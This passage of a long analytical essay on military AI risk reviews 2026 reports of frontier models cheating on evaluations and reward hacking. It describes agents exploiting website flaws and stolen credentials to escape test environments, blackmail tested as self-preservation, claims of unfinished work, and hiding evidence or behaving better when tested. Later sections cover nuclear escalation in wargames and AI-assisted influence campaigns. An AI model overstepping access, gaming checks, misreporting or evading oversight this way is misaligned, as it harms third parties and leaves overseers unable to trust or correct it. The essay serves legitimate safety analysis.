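Much of the best evidence for the first premise of *Off Target* appeared after its publication in March 2026. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found cheating in at least one in six successful runs on its hardest tasks. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) calls these runs "apparently-successful" because the model had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way.

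The one-in-six figure is a share of successes, so it can make cheating look more common than it is. If a model tries 100 very hard tasks, solves 20 honestly and gets through four by cheating, then four of its 24 successes, or one in six, are false, although it cheated its way through only 4 percent of the tasks. One in six is still the relevant figure for someone who sees only a message that the job is done.

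In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every frontier model in a study of hacking exercises cheated or tried to, although none had been prompted to do so. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model left the exercise's defined scope or did something the written rules explicitly prohibited. Another language model read the full record of each run and labelled the violations.

In some cases, the models recognised the rules and broke them anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action in its written reasoning and then took it, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself. A hacking exercise invites rule-breaking, so these rates may not carry over to tasks such as summarising reports.

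The most serious incident also came to light in July. OpenAI was testing two models on a cybersecurity task in an environment without internet access. The models found unknown software flaws, moved through OpenAI's network to an online computer, and worked out that the answers were probably stored at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They then broke into its systems using stolen passwords and more unknown flaws. CNAS says the available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of this only about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. The models were rewarded for a correct answer and obtained it without doing the exercise, which makes this an unusually clear case of specification gaming.

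Anthropic tested whether training can cause such behaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 of the company's own training tasks in which its researchers had found reward hacking or thought it possible. In simulations, this model tried to escape its test environment, attack internal systems and outside infrastructure, and alter its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released behaved as dangerously, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026).

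This is strong evidence of causation because the researchers changed one thing and compared the results. They had picked the tasks for their flaws, so the training contained an unusually high share of flawed tasks. Ordinary training has also contained flawed tasks, though a smaller share. When Anthropic reviewed the tasks it was using in April 2026, more than 10 percent had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings.

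### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local government agencies. The company described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the clearest example. A university's public analysis tool returned an error when Claude Mythos Preview tried to use it in an evaluation. The model found a script on the server that would return any requested file, used it to copy the script's own code, and discovered in that code a flaw that let outsiders run commands. It then finished its calculations on the university's server.

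Claude Mythos 5 twice obtained public data that normally costs money. In one evaluation, it had to identify the place in a photograph and tried a local government's property map. It could not click on the map as a person would, so it took access tokens (codes that a server accepts as permission) from a settings file and queried the server directly. In the other case, during a company researcher's ordinary work, the model used a token from a state agency's dashboard to query a database without paying.

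In these three cases Claude worked on the task it was given but disregarded the limits on it. This still fits the definition of misalignment, because the developer wanted the task completed within those limits. A reward that counts only completion leaves out the limits, just as Hamilton's points for missile sites left out the veto.

Other cases in the report fit the definition less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted several because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. The same model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder while making up example tasks on randomly chosen pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, and Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was generating sample content. Fabrication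 and loose instructions explain the tip better than an unintended goal does. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and said that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. OpenAI has had similar trouble with agents on civilian sites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had meddled with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI also apologised for an agent that hacked an Australian health data portal.

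### Adoption, test conditions and access

Armed forces are adopting frontier models. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 openly tolerates imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. According to The Indian Express, it aims to give advanced AI tools to the Pentagon's three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels". China's armed forces are also working to build language models into their command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS. In most known uses, the models still read, write or rank material, and a person takes the next step.

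CNAS describes war as a setting of friction, deception and rapid change, where opponents also try to disrupt the AI. A wrong goal can stay hidden until a situation arises in which it leads somewhere different from the right one. If that happens in one of every 1,000 test scenarios, a model has about a 61 percent chance of getting through 500 tests without showing it:

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

If it happens in one of every 20 wartime tasks, the fault is almost certain to appear within 100 of them:

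1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99

Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the true value of the second. The paper notes that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make misaligned behaviour more likely. It suggests one unusual reason they might, which is that stories about military AI turning on its operators are common in the text that models learn from. Hamilton's anecdote, which spread widely online, is one such story. There is some evidence that these stories influence behaviour. Anthropic traced an earlier tendency of Claude to blackmail people in tests to internet writing about evil, self-preserving AI (reported in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

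The claim that access will widen is a forecast. A model that analyses intelligence well is more useful with more data, and one that plans operations well is more useful when connected to command systems, so commanders will have reasons to relax the limits. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics to offensive cyber operations. Access can also shrink. After its October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, although such a pause would be harder for an army in the middle of a war.

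### How far the tests carry over

Critics often say that the tests are contrived. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers placed models in an invented company, where emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that the model was due to be decommissioned. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. The researchers accepted that so many cues would rarely occur together in real life, and Anthropic now says that its newer models no longer behave this way. CNAS replies that a failure in a contrived scenario still limits how far a developer can vouch for a model in other scenarios. That is true, but such a test cannot show how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use, let alone in war. The criticism applies much less to the October cases, which involved ordinary public web pages.

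Faulty tests also explain some of the real incidents. Between January and July 2026, Claude models attacked outside organisations in four evaluations. In each case, Anthropic's partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, while the model's instructions said it was not. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to quit, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. When it could not exit, it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a third party's machine. In its reasoning, it almost always treated that machine as part of the exercise.

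A false belief explains that attack better than a wrong goal does. The same kind of mistake could still do harm in war, where instructions are often wrong too. A military agent told that everything it can reach belongs to the enemy might attack a hospital's server. The behaviour of the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face is harder to excuse, because their environment really was isolated until they broke out of it.

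Anthropic said the models in its July disclosures also ran without the classifiers and monitoring it adds before release. The company has since built tools that detect and block behaviour like that in the October report, and in its tests they stopped every reported case. Blocking known cases is easier than blocking new ones, as the tower in Hamilton's story illustrates. The risk to an armed force depends heavily on whether its own version of a model has equivalent safeguards.

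Misaligned behaviour has so far been milder in deployment than in experiments, as CNAS acknowledges, but it does occur. In conversations representative of real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have done things that its written reasoning showed it had not done. Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. In some evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

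These findings seem to conflict, because a model that behaves well only under observation should behave worse in deployment. The likely explanation is that experimenters look for extreme situations, which ordinary users rarely create, though soldiers may create them more often.

In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI had reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. The concern is reasonable, but it makes any test result, good or bad, a cause for worry. To avoid this, evaluators need evidence beyond the model's visible behaviour, which METR says requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

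The best reason to think the present danger is small is that models have limited access to other systems. A model that only summarises reports cannot fire a missile or copy itself to another computer, whatever goal it has learned to pursue. Models' limited ability protects less than it used to. According to CNAS, models in 2025 lacked the hacking skill to escape from a reasonably secure environment, but the OpenAI models had enough by July 2026. Even a model with little access can do some damage in office work. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a change to a program's code and mislabelled a transcript, any of which could mislead an intelligence staff.

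### No known case in a military operation

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a military operation in which an AI system pursued a goal its makers did not intend. News searches for one turn up the Chinese ship, but the fault there was fabrication. The Patriots in 2003 followed their written rules, the drone in Zaporizhzhia headed for the kind of target its operators had chosen, and the old database entry behind the Minab strike came from people.

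The absence of reported cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Armed forces classify their failures, and OpenAI seems to have learned of its own only from a victim's public statement. A system pursuing the wrong goal can also appear to be making ordinary mistakes. Suppose developers reward a target-recommendation program each time a commander approves its proposal. Careful commanders would mostly approve good targets, but hurried ones would approve targets that look convincing on a screen, and the program would learn to propose more of those. Nobody has reported that Maven or any other military system learns this way.

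An investigator who examined one bad strike recommended by such a program would probably blame misrecognition or a rushed review. The wrong goal would show up only across many recommendations, or in a military version of the coin experiment that kept the targets the same and varied how convincing they looked. CNAS recommends that armed forces also run tests in which a team of people plays a misaligned model, with the same access to email and code that the model would have, and tries to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. The testers do not need to know what goal the model has learned.

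## Escalation by language models in simulated crises

A language model can give dangerous advice without having learned a wrong goal. For example, a government might want to end a naval blockade without a war, and a model might advise its staff to sink one of the blockading ships, which would escalate the conflict. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn arranged such moves as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a political dispute to all-out nuclear war. The most important step is from conventional to nuclear weapons, which no state has taken since 1945.

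Governments sometimes escalate on purpose, to make an opponent back down. Escalation is accidental when it results from something nobody ordered, such as a misfire. It is inadvertent when a government orders an action that the opponent sees as far more serious than the government intended. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to protect its aircraft without knowing that the enemy also relies on that radar to detect nuclear missiles. In most experiments with language models, the researchers gave the models no clear policy to follow, so it is hard to tell whether escalation was unintended.

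The earliest experiments used models that are now long out of date. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five off-the-shelf models as leaders of fictional countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and on rare occasions they chose nuclear strikes. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a fictional US-China crisis and found the models more aggressive in some set-ups.

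### Payne's nuclear tournament

The most detailed experiment since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in pairs, with each model leading a nuclear power. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more warheads (1,944 against 347) and the other had a larger army, roughly as in the early Cold War.

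In each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal, stating what it intended to do, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The menu had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave every option a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

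The game also included accidents. Nuclear-level actions started at 125, with an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each such action carried a risk of 5 to 15 percent that the program would replace it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. Small risks like these add up quickly. At 10 percent per action, ten actions bring the chance of at least one accident to about 65 percent:

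1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the range Payne calls tactical nuclear use, which begins with a strike on a single military target. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as a threat to destroy major cities. The table shows how often each model reached these levels in its 14 games.

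| Model | Tactical use (450 or higher) | Strategic threat (850 or higher) | Full nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The label "use" is slightly too strong. The threats at 850 and 950 rank above a limited strike, so a model that made such a threat counts as having used nuclear weapons even if it never fired one. The share of games with actual use may be somewhat below 95 percent. Actions in this range were also infrequent within games. Payne counted 28 among some 650 choices, excluding final turns.

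Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### Deadlines, accidents and missing concessions

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns, and GPT-5.2 lost all four of those it played against other models. Its median peak was 175, which meant moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with deadlines, its median peak rose to 900, and it reached the nuclear-use range every time. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

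Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one test may be aggressive in another, and the results support this well. It is less certain that the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. One scenario stated that the side that struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Another described defeat as the end of the nation's independence and told the model to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline caused the change.

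Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the game about striking first. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice pushed its actions to the top of the ladder, once from 950 and once from 725. In the second case, the model had described its strikes as controlled and limited to military targets. This escalation was unintended, although a random number generator caused it. The model's choice still mattered, because an accident does more harm higher up the ladder. The same three-rung jump that turns an announcement about nuclear weapons into a nuclear threat turns a campaign of tactical strikes into the destruction of cities.

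No model chose any of the eight options below zero, which ran from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9 percent of cases). Losing models sometimes reduced their violence but never made a concession. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for models to learn, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

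The game's rules could be a simpler explanation. The side on the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs' values. If one side makes border incursions (50), an opponent who returns to the start line (0) faces a gap of 50, while one who proposes a ceasefire (−15) faces a gap of 65 and loses more ground. The game could end in victory, surrender or mutual destruction, or at the turn limit, but not in a settlement. The models were not shown the values, but they were shown the results of earlier turns, and several scenarios included a warning that backing down would invite further challenges.

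A person trying to win Payne's game would probably have avoided concessions too. Real leaders can gain from them. President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 by privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. The game had no way to reward such a deal, so the models' lack of concessions is weak evidence about how they would advise a government that wanted a deal.

### Nuclear threats in single questions

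*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real state was making the decision. Eight models each answered the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

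The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model. Claude never recommended nuclear use.

This seems to contradict Payne's results, but a game gives the players many chances to cross the line, and one crossing is enough for the whole game to count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each of the two players had an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, about half of such games would include nuclear use:

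1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 0.48

The gap between 48 and 95 percent must have other causes, such as the pressure that builds during a crisis, the rules that rewarded higher rungs, or the threats that Payne's range includes.

The answers were also inconsistent, with all five runs of a model matching on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, this figure was 42 percent. An officer who asked such a question only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

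Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when the decision-maker's state was North Korea, 20 percent when it was Pakistan and 10 percent when it was the United States. This could reflect a bias against certain countries or real differences in policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues do not try to decide between these explanations. Changes in wording had a smaller effect than the choice of state. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the rate by eight percentage points for DeepSeek and by four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models.

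### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

Escalation can also mean attacking a wider range of targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations of an air war among six invented nations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per nation each turn from a menu of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp, and five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as bridges and power stations.

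Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each type of strike by averaging the deaths in three historical attacks. The last two columns of the table show the average of these estimates over all strikes on civilian and dual-use targets.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Estimated deaths per strike, turns 1–4 | Estimated deaths per strike, turns 10–14 |
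|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.5 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.9 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The models made few strikes on civilian targets compared with what the game allowed. Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 actions per simulation. Choosing these at random from the menu would produce about 42 such strikes, and even Llama made fewer than four. The models therefore strongly tended to avoid civilian targets, but did not do so reliably. They did not have to identify these targets themselves, because the menu described each one in words.

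Half of the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. With only 30 simulations per model, the difference in the number of civilian strikes is statistically clear only between Llama and Gemini. The rise in estimated deaths over time is more consistent, appearing in all three models, and suggests that testing with single questions would miss part of the problem.

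A strike on a hospital is better evidence of unintended behaviour than a nuclear threat in Payne's game, because the strike would violate the policy of any armed force that follows the law of war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues that tested disobedience directly. Models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not eliminate this behaviour.

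### From simulation to practice

None of these experiments tested a model inside a real command. As in the Vals AI tests, the researchers used public versions, and no officer reviewed the model's choices before they took effect. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model configured for a particular job may behave differently and needs its own tests. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two researchers who work with wargames, argue that games between models produce data about models, not about crises that people run (Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*).

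Panda and Reddie's explanation of their results gives some reason to expect the same behaviour in practice. They think models escalate because the available writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while officials express their doubts in private, so the doubts do not enter the training data. A military model built on a commercial one would start with the same imbalance. Further training might correct it, but somebody would have to test whether it had.

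League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes from the design of the games instead. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their simulated crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the analysts gave that country the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and the models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so the analysts cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goal and the menu.

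If League and Dawson are right, a staff that asked for ways to avoid a war would get calmer advice, but commanders often have orders to win. Users may be able to limit the problem. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, substantially reduced escalation in an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical interventions. But framing can also make models less restrained. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Because models are this sensitive to framing, a simulation does not prove whether a configured system would escalate.

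There is little data on how people, the natural standard of comparison, play the same games. The studies by Payne, by Jensen and colleagues, and by Drinkall had no human players. The best evidence is still *Human vs. Machine*, which drew on 107 national security experts in its first version and 214 in its final one. Models and experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. In an account for the Carnegie Council (2024), the researchers describe a model that was instructed to avoid friendly casualties and opened fire to comply, which turned a standoff into combat.

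Human players sometimes escalate too. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame with senior officials, ended in a large nuclear exchange. League and Dawson point out that games generally push players towards action. Frequent escalation in a game is therefore a worrying sign about models only if people escalate less in the same game.

### How advice could change a human decision

Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model can influence that decision without having any part in the launch. People made every decision about the Chinese ship, and a chatbot's false claim still nearly led to an armed boarding. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI in and around nuclear command systems may give leaders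 false confidence in their information.

The effect of advice depends on how often leaders follow it and on what they would have done without it. Let *w* be the share of cases in which they simply adopt the model's recommendation:

rate with advice = (1 − w) × rate without advice + w × model's rate

Suppose that leaders without advice would threaten nuclear force in 5 percent of crises, that the model recommends it in 23 percent, and that leaders adopt the model's recommendation 30 percent of the time. The rate of threats would roughly double, to 10.4 percent. If leaders without advice would make the threat in 30 percent of crises, the same model would lower the rate slightly, to about 28 percent. Showing that advice makes crises more dangerous therefore requires evidence that models are more aggressive than the people they advise, which the benchmark can't provide because it has no human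 answers.

Some early evidence concerns AI as an opponent rather than an adviser. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from an institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame in which people from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI. The AI team's moves shaped the crisis and put pressure on the human players. This result shows that models can affect human decisions in a game, but it does not show how often an officer would accept a model's recommendation.

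Experiments could measure how AI advice affects human decisions about escalation. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* describes simplified wargames that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with and without AI support for the human players. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes the same comparison for military tasks in general. For escalation, the most useful experiment would also vary the model, giving some teams a cautious one and others an aggressive one. If both groups made similar choices, the differences between models would matter much less.

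### When two automated systems react to each other

A human decision-maker needs time to reject bad advice. Fujimoto and Benz list speed and autonomy among the features of military AI that create new ways for conflicts to escalate. The danger is greatest when both sides automate their responses, because each system then reacts to the other's output.

Suppose that two countries patrol a strait with armed drones, and that each country has programmed its drones to answer any attack with exactly equal force. Neither government intends to escalate. But the sensors on both sides overestimate every attack by 10 percent, so each reply is 10 percent stronger than the attack it answers:

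force after n replies = force of the first attack × 1.1^n

If each reply takes two seconds, there are 30 replies in a minute, and the last is about 17 times as strong as the first attack. An officer who needs a minute to understand what is happening would be too late. If a person had to approve each reply and took ten minutes to do so, the same 30 replies would take five hours, leaving the governments ample time to talk to each other. If the sensors underestimated each attack by 10 percent, the exchange would die out. The outcome depends on a small error that both sides may be unaware of, and testing one system alone would not reveal it.

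Payne's games offer some evidence that the pairing of models affects escalation. When Claude played a copy of itself, the game became nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. These were single games in different scenarios, though. The tournament also did not test the effect of speed, because the models did not have to act within seconds.

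There appears to be no well-documented public case of two opposing military systems escalating a fight without human decisions. The closest incident in the Patriot's 2003 record involved one machine and one person: a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar. There are clearer examples in commerce. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers' programs were setting their prices based on each other's. One repeatedly set its price slightly below the other's, while the other set its price about 27 percent higher, until a textbook about flies cost more than $23 million.

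During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 percent and most of the way back up within about half an hour. A five-second pause in one important market, which the exchange could impose on every trader at once, helped to stop the fall. Two opposing armed forces have no authority that can do this to both, so each would have to limit its own system, for example by requiring human approval for any reply above a certain level of force. In the example of the strait, a limit on one side would be enough to stop the spiral, as long as the other side's drones only answered attacks.

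## What AI does in influence campaigns and where it goes wrong

Influence campaigns seldom have to react within seconds, and their operators have used AI mainly to save labour. Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can read the requests of users they have banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine campaigns that used its Claude models. Their operators included governments, state media, private firms and an opposition movement in exile. OpenAI published several similar reports in 2026. The companies can see little of what happens to the material after it leaves their software, and their records don't cover campaigns that run on downloaded models. Their cases are therefore better evidence of how operators use AI than of how many use it.

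### From choosing an audience to reporting results

Operators first decide whom to influence and what to tell them. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes documents from GoLaxy, a private Chinese company, about using AI to research and profile American lawmakers. Other operators join an existing dispute. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in China who had ChatGPT write comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills. These users probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, and nothing suggests that a model chose the topic for them.

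A campaign also needs people who appear to hold its views. A language model can write a scholar's biography in seconds, but it can't create the library records that would support it. An Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine articles under their names and pitch the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of them between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian campaign that published 53 articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. The university's library has no record of him, and his photograph matches one of a law student in St Petersburg.

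Automation has gone furthest in writing and translation. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, set up about 70 fake news sites in mid-2025 and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from real news stories, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different readers. Each answer had to follow a fixed data format, with an exact length and three or four internal links, so that a program could publish it automatically. Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the work. However, 318 of the articles concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Shivam reports in *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* that they largely supported the Congolese government's position on mineral deals and Rwanda.

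State operators use similar methods. The research firm Graphika identified 11 websites that used AI to summarise articles from CGTN, China's international broadcaster, and published the summaries in four languages. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce daily content for a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded in 2017.

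Operators often use other tools for sound and video. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made videos with other companies' AI. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, another Russian group spread a fake recording of a state water company employee warning that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian account of the case, reports that the Bolivian government issued a denial.

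Operators aligned with the West do much the same. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, studied more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. While Israel was bombing Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, the accounts posted a video of the strike that was probably AI-generated. Citizen Lab thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor. KQED reports that an earlier Israeli operation, by the firm Stoic, used AI to write articles, comments and biographies for fake accounts.

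Influence campaigns partly automate their replies to other users. Chinese operators have generated whole discussions in bulk, with one of their accounts posting a comment and others answering it. Some campaigns also talk to real people. The Russian users in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) generated answers to real posts on the newsletter site Substack, usually with a request to follow their channel. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran.

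Operators also use AI to report results and evaluate staff. A Russian group that targeted Latin America, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for its superiors, according to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score articles by the station's staff on political criteria and recommend whom to dismiss.

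Other companies have seen AI used for the same range of tasks. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) found that influence operators used Google's Gemini model for research, personas, translation and messaging. Iranian groups accounted for three quarters of this use. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) counted more than 200 cases of AI-made fake content from foreign adversaries in July 2025, over twice as many as a year earlier. Neither figure measures the effect on audiences.

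### Swarms, bot networks and human accounts

An AI swarm would join most of these steps into one system. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

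A bot network also has many accounts, but they repeat prepared messages on a schedule, so investigators can find them by looking for accounts that post the same words at the same time. A person who posts machine-written text from their own account belongs to neither group, because the account has a real owner who decides whether to post. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for human accounts that deliver centrally shaped AI content.

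LKM's network had some features of a swarm. About 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 commenting accounts served the same campaign as its sites. But Anthropic did not report that the network adapted to readers in real time. Other campaigns worked more like production lines than swarms. They gave Claude permanent files of doctrine, approved sources and banned words, and ran software that called the model in fixed batches. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first.

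Researchers have built some of the components in experiments. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran four small models on ordinary consumer hardware. Each model had to write as one of eight personas, such as an aggressive, sarcastic user on the far right. It answered 180 discussion threads from Reddit, replying once to the opening post and once to the comment that had best changed the poster's mind:

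8 personas × 180 threads × 2 kinds of reply × 4 models = 11,520 replies

A language model then scored how well each reply kept to its persona's style, tone and political stance. The scores depended more on the persona than on the model that wrote the reply, which suggests that a propagandist would gain little by switching among the four models. The scoring model was a version of one of those four, and no person rated the replies, so the scores are weak evidence of how human readers would react.

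*IO Factory* simulates a whole campaign on an artificial social network with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents are civilians and others are operators, who receive private instructions from a manager. The researchers run the simulation with and without the operators and compare the civilians' beliefs:

lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − movement without them

If average support for a policy rose from 40 to 46 with the operators and from 40 to 42 without them, the lift would be four points. But the researchers set the rule for how much a post can change a simulated civilian's opinion. The simulation can show what follows from such a rule and help defenders practise, but it does not estimate how persuadable real people are.

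### What goes wrong for the operator

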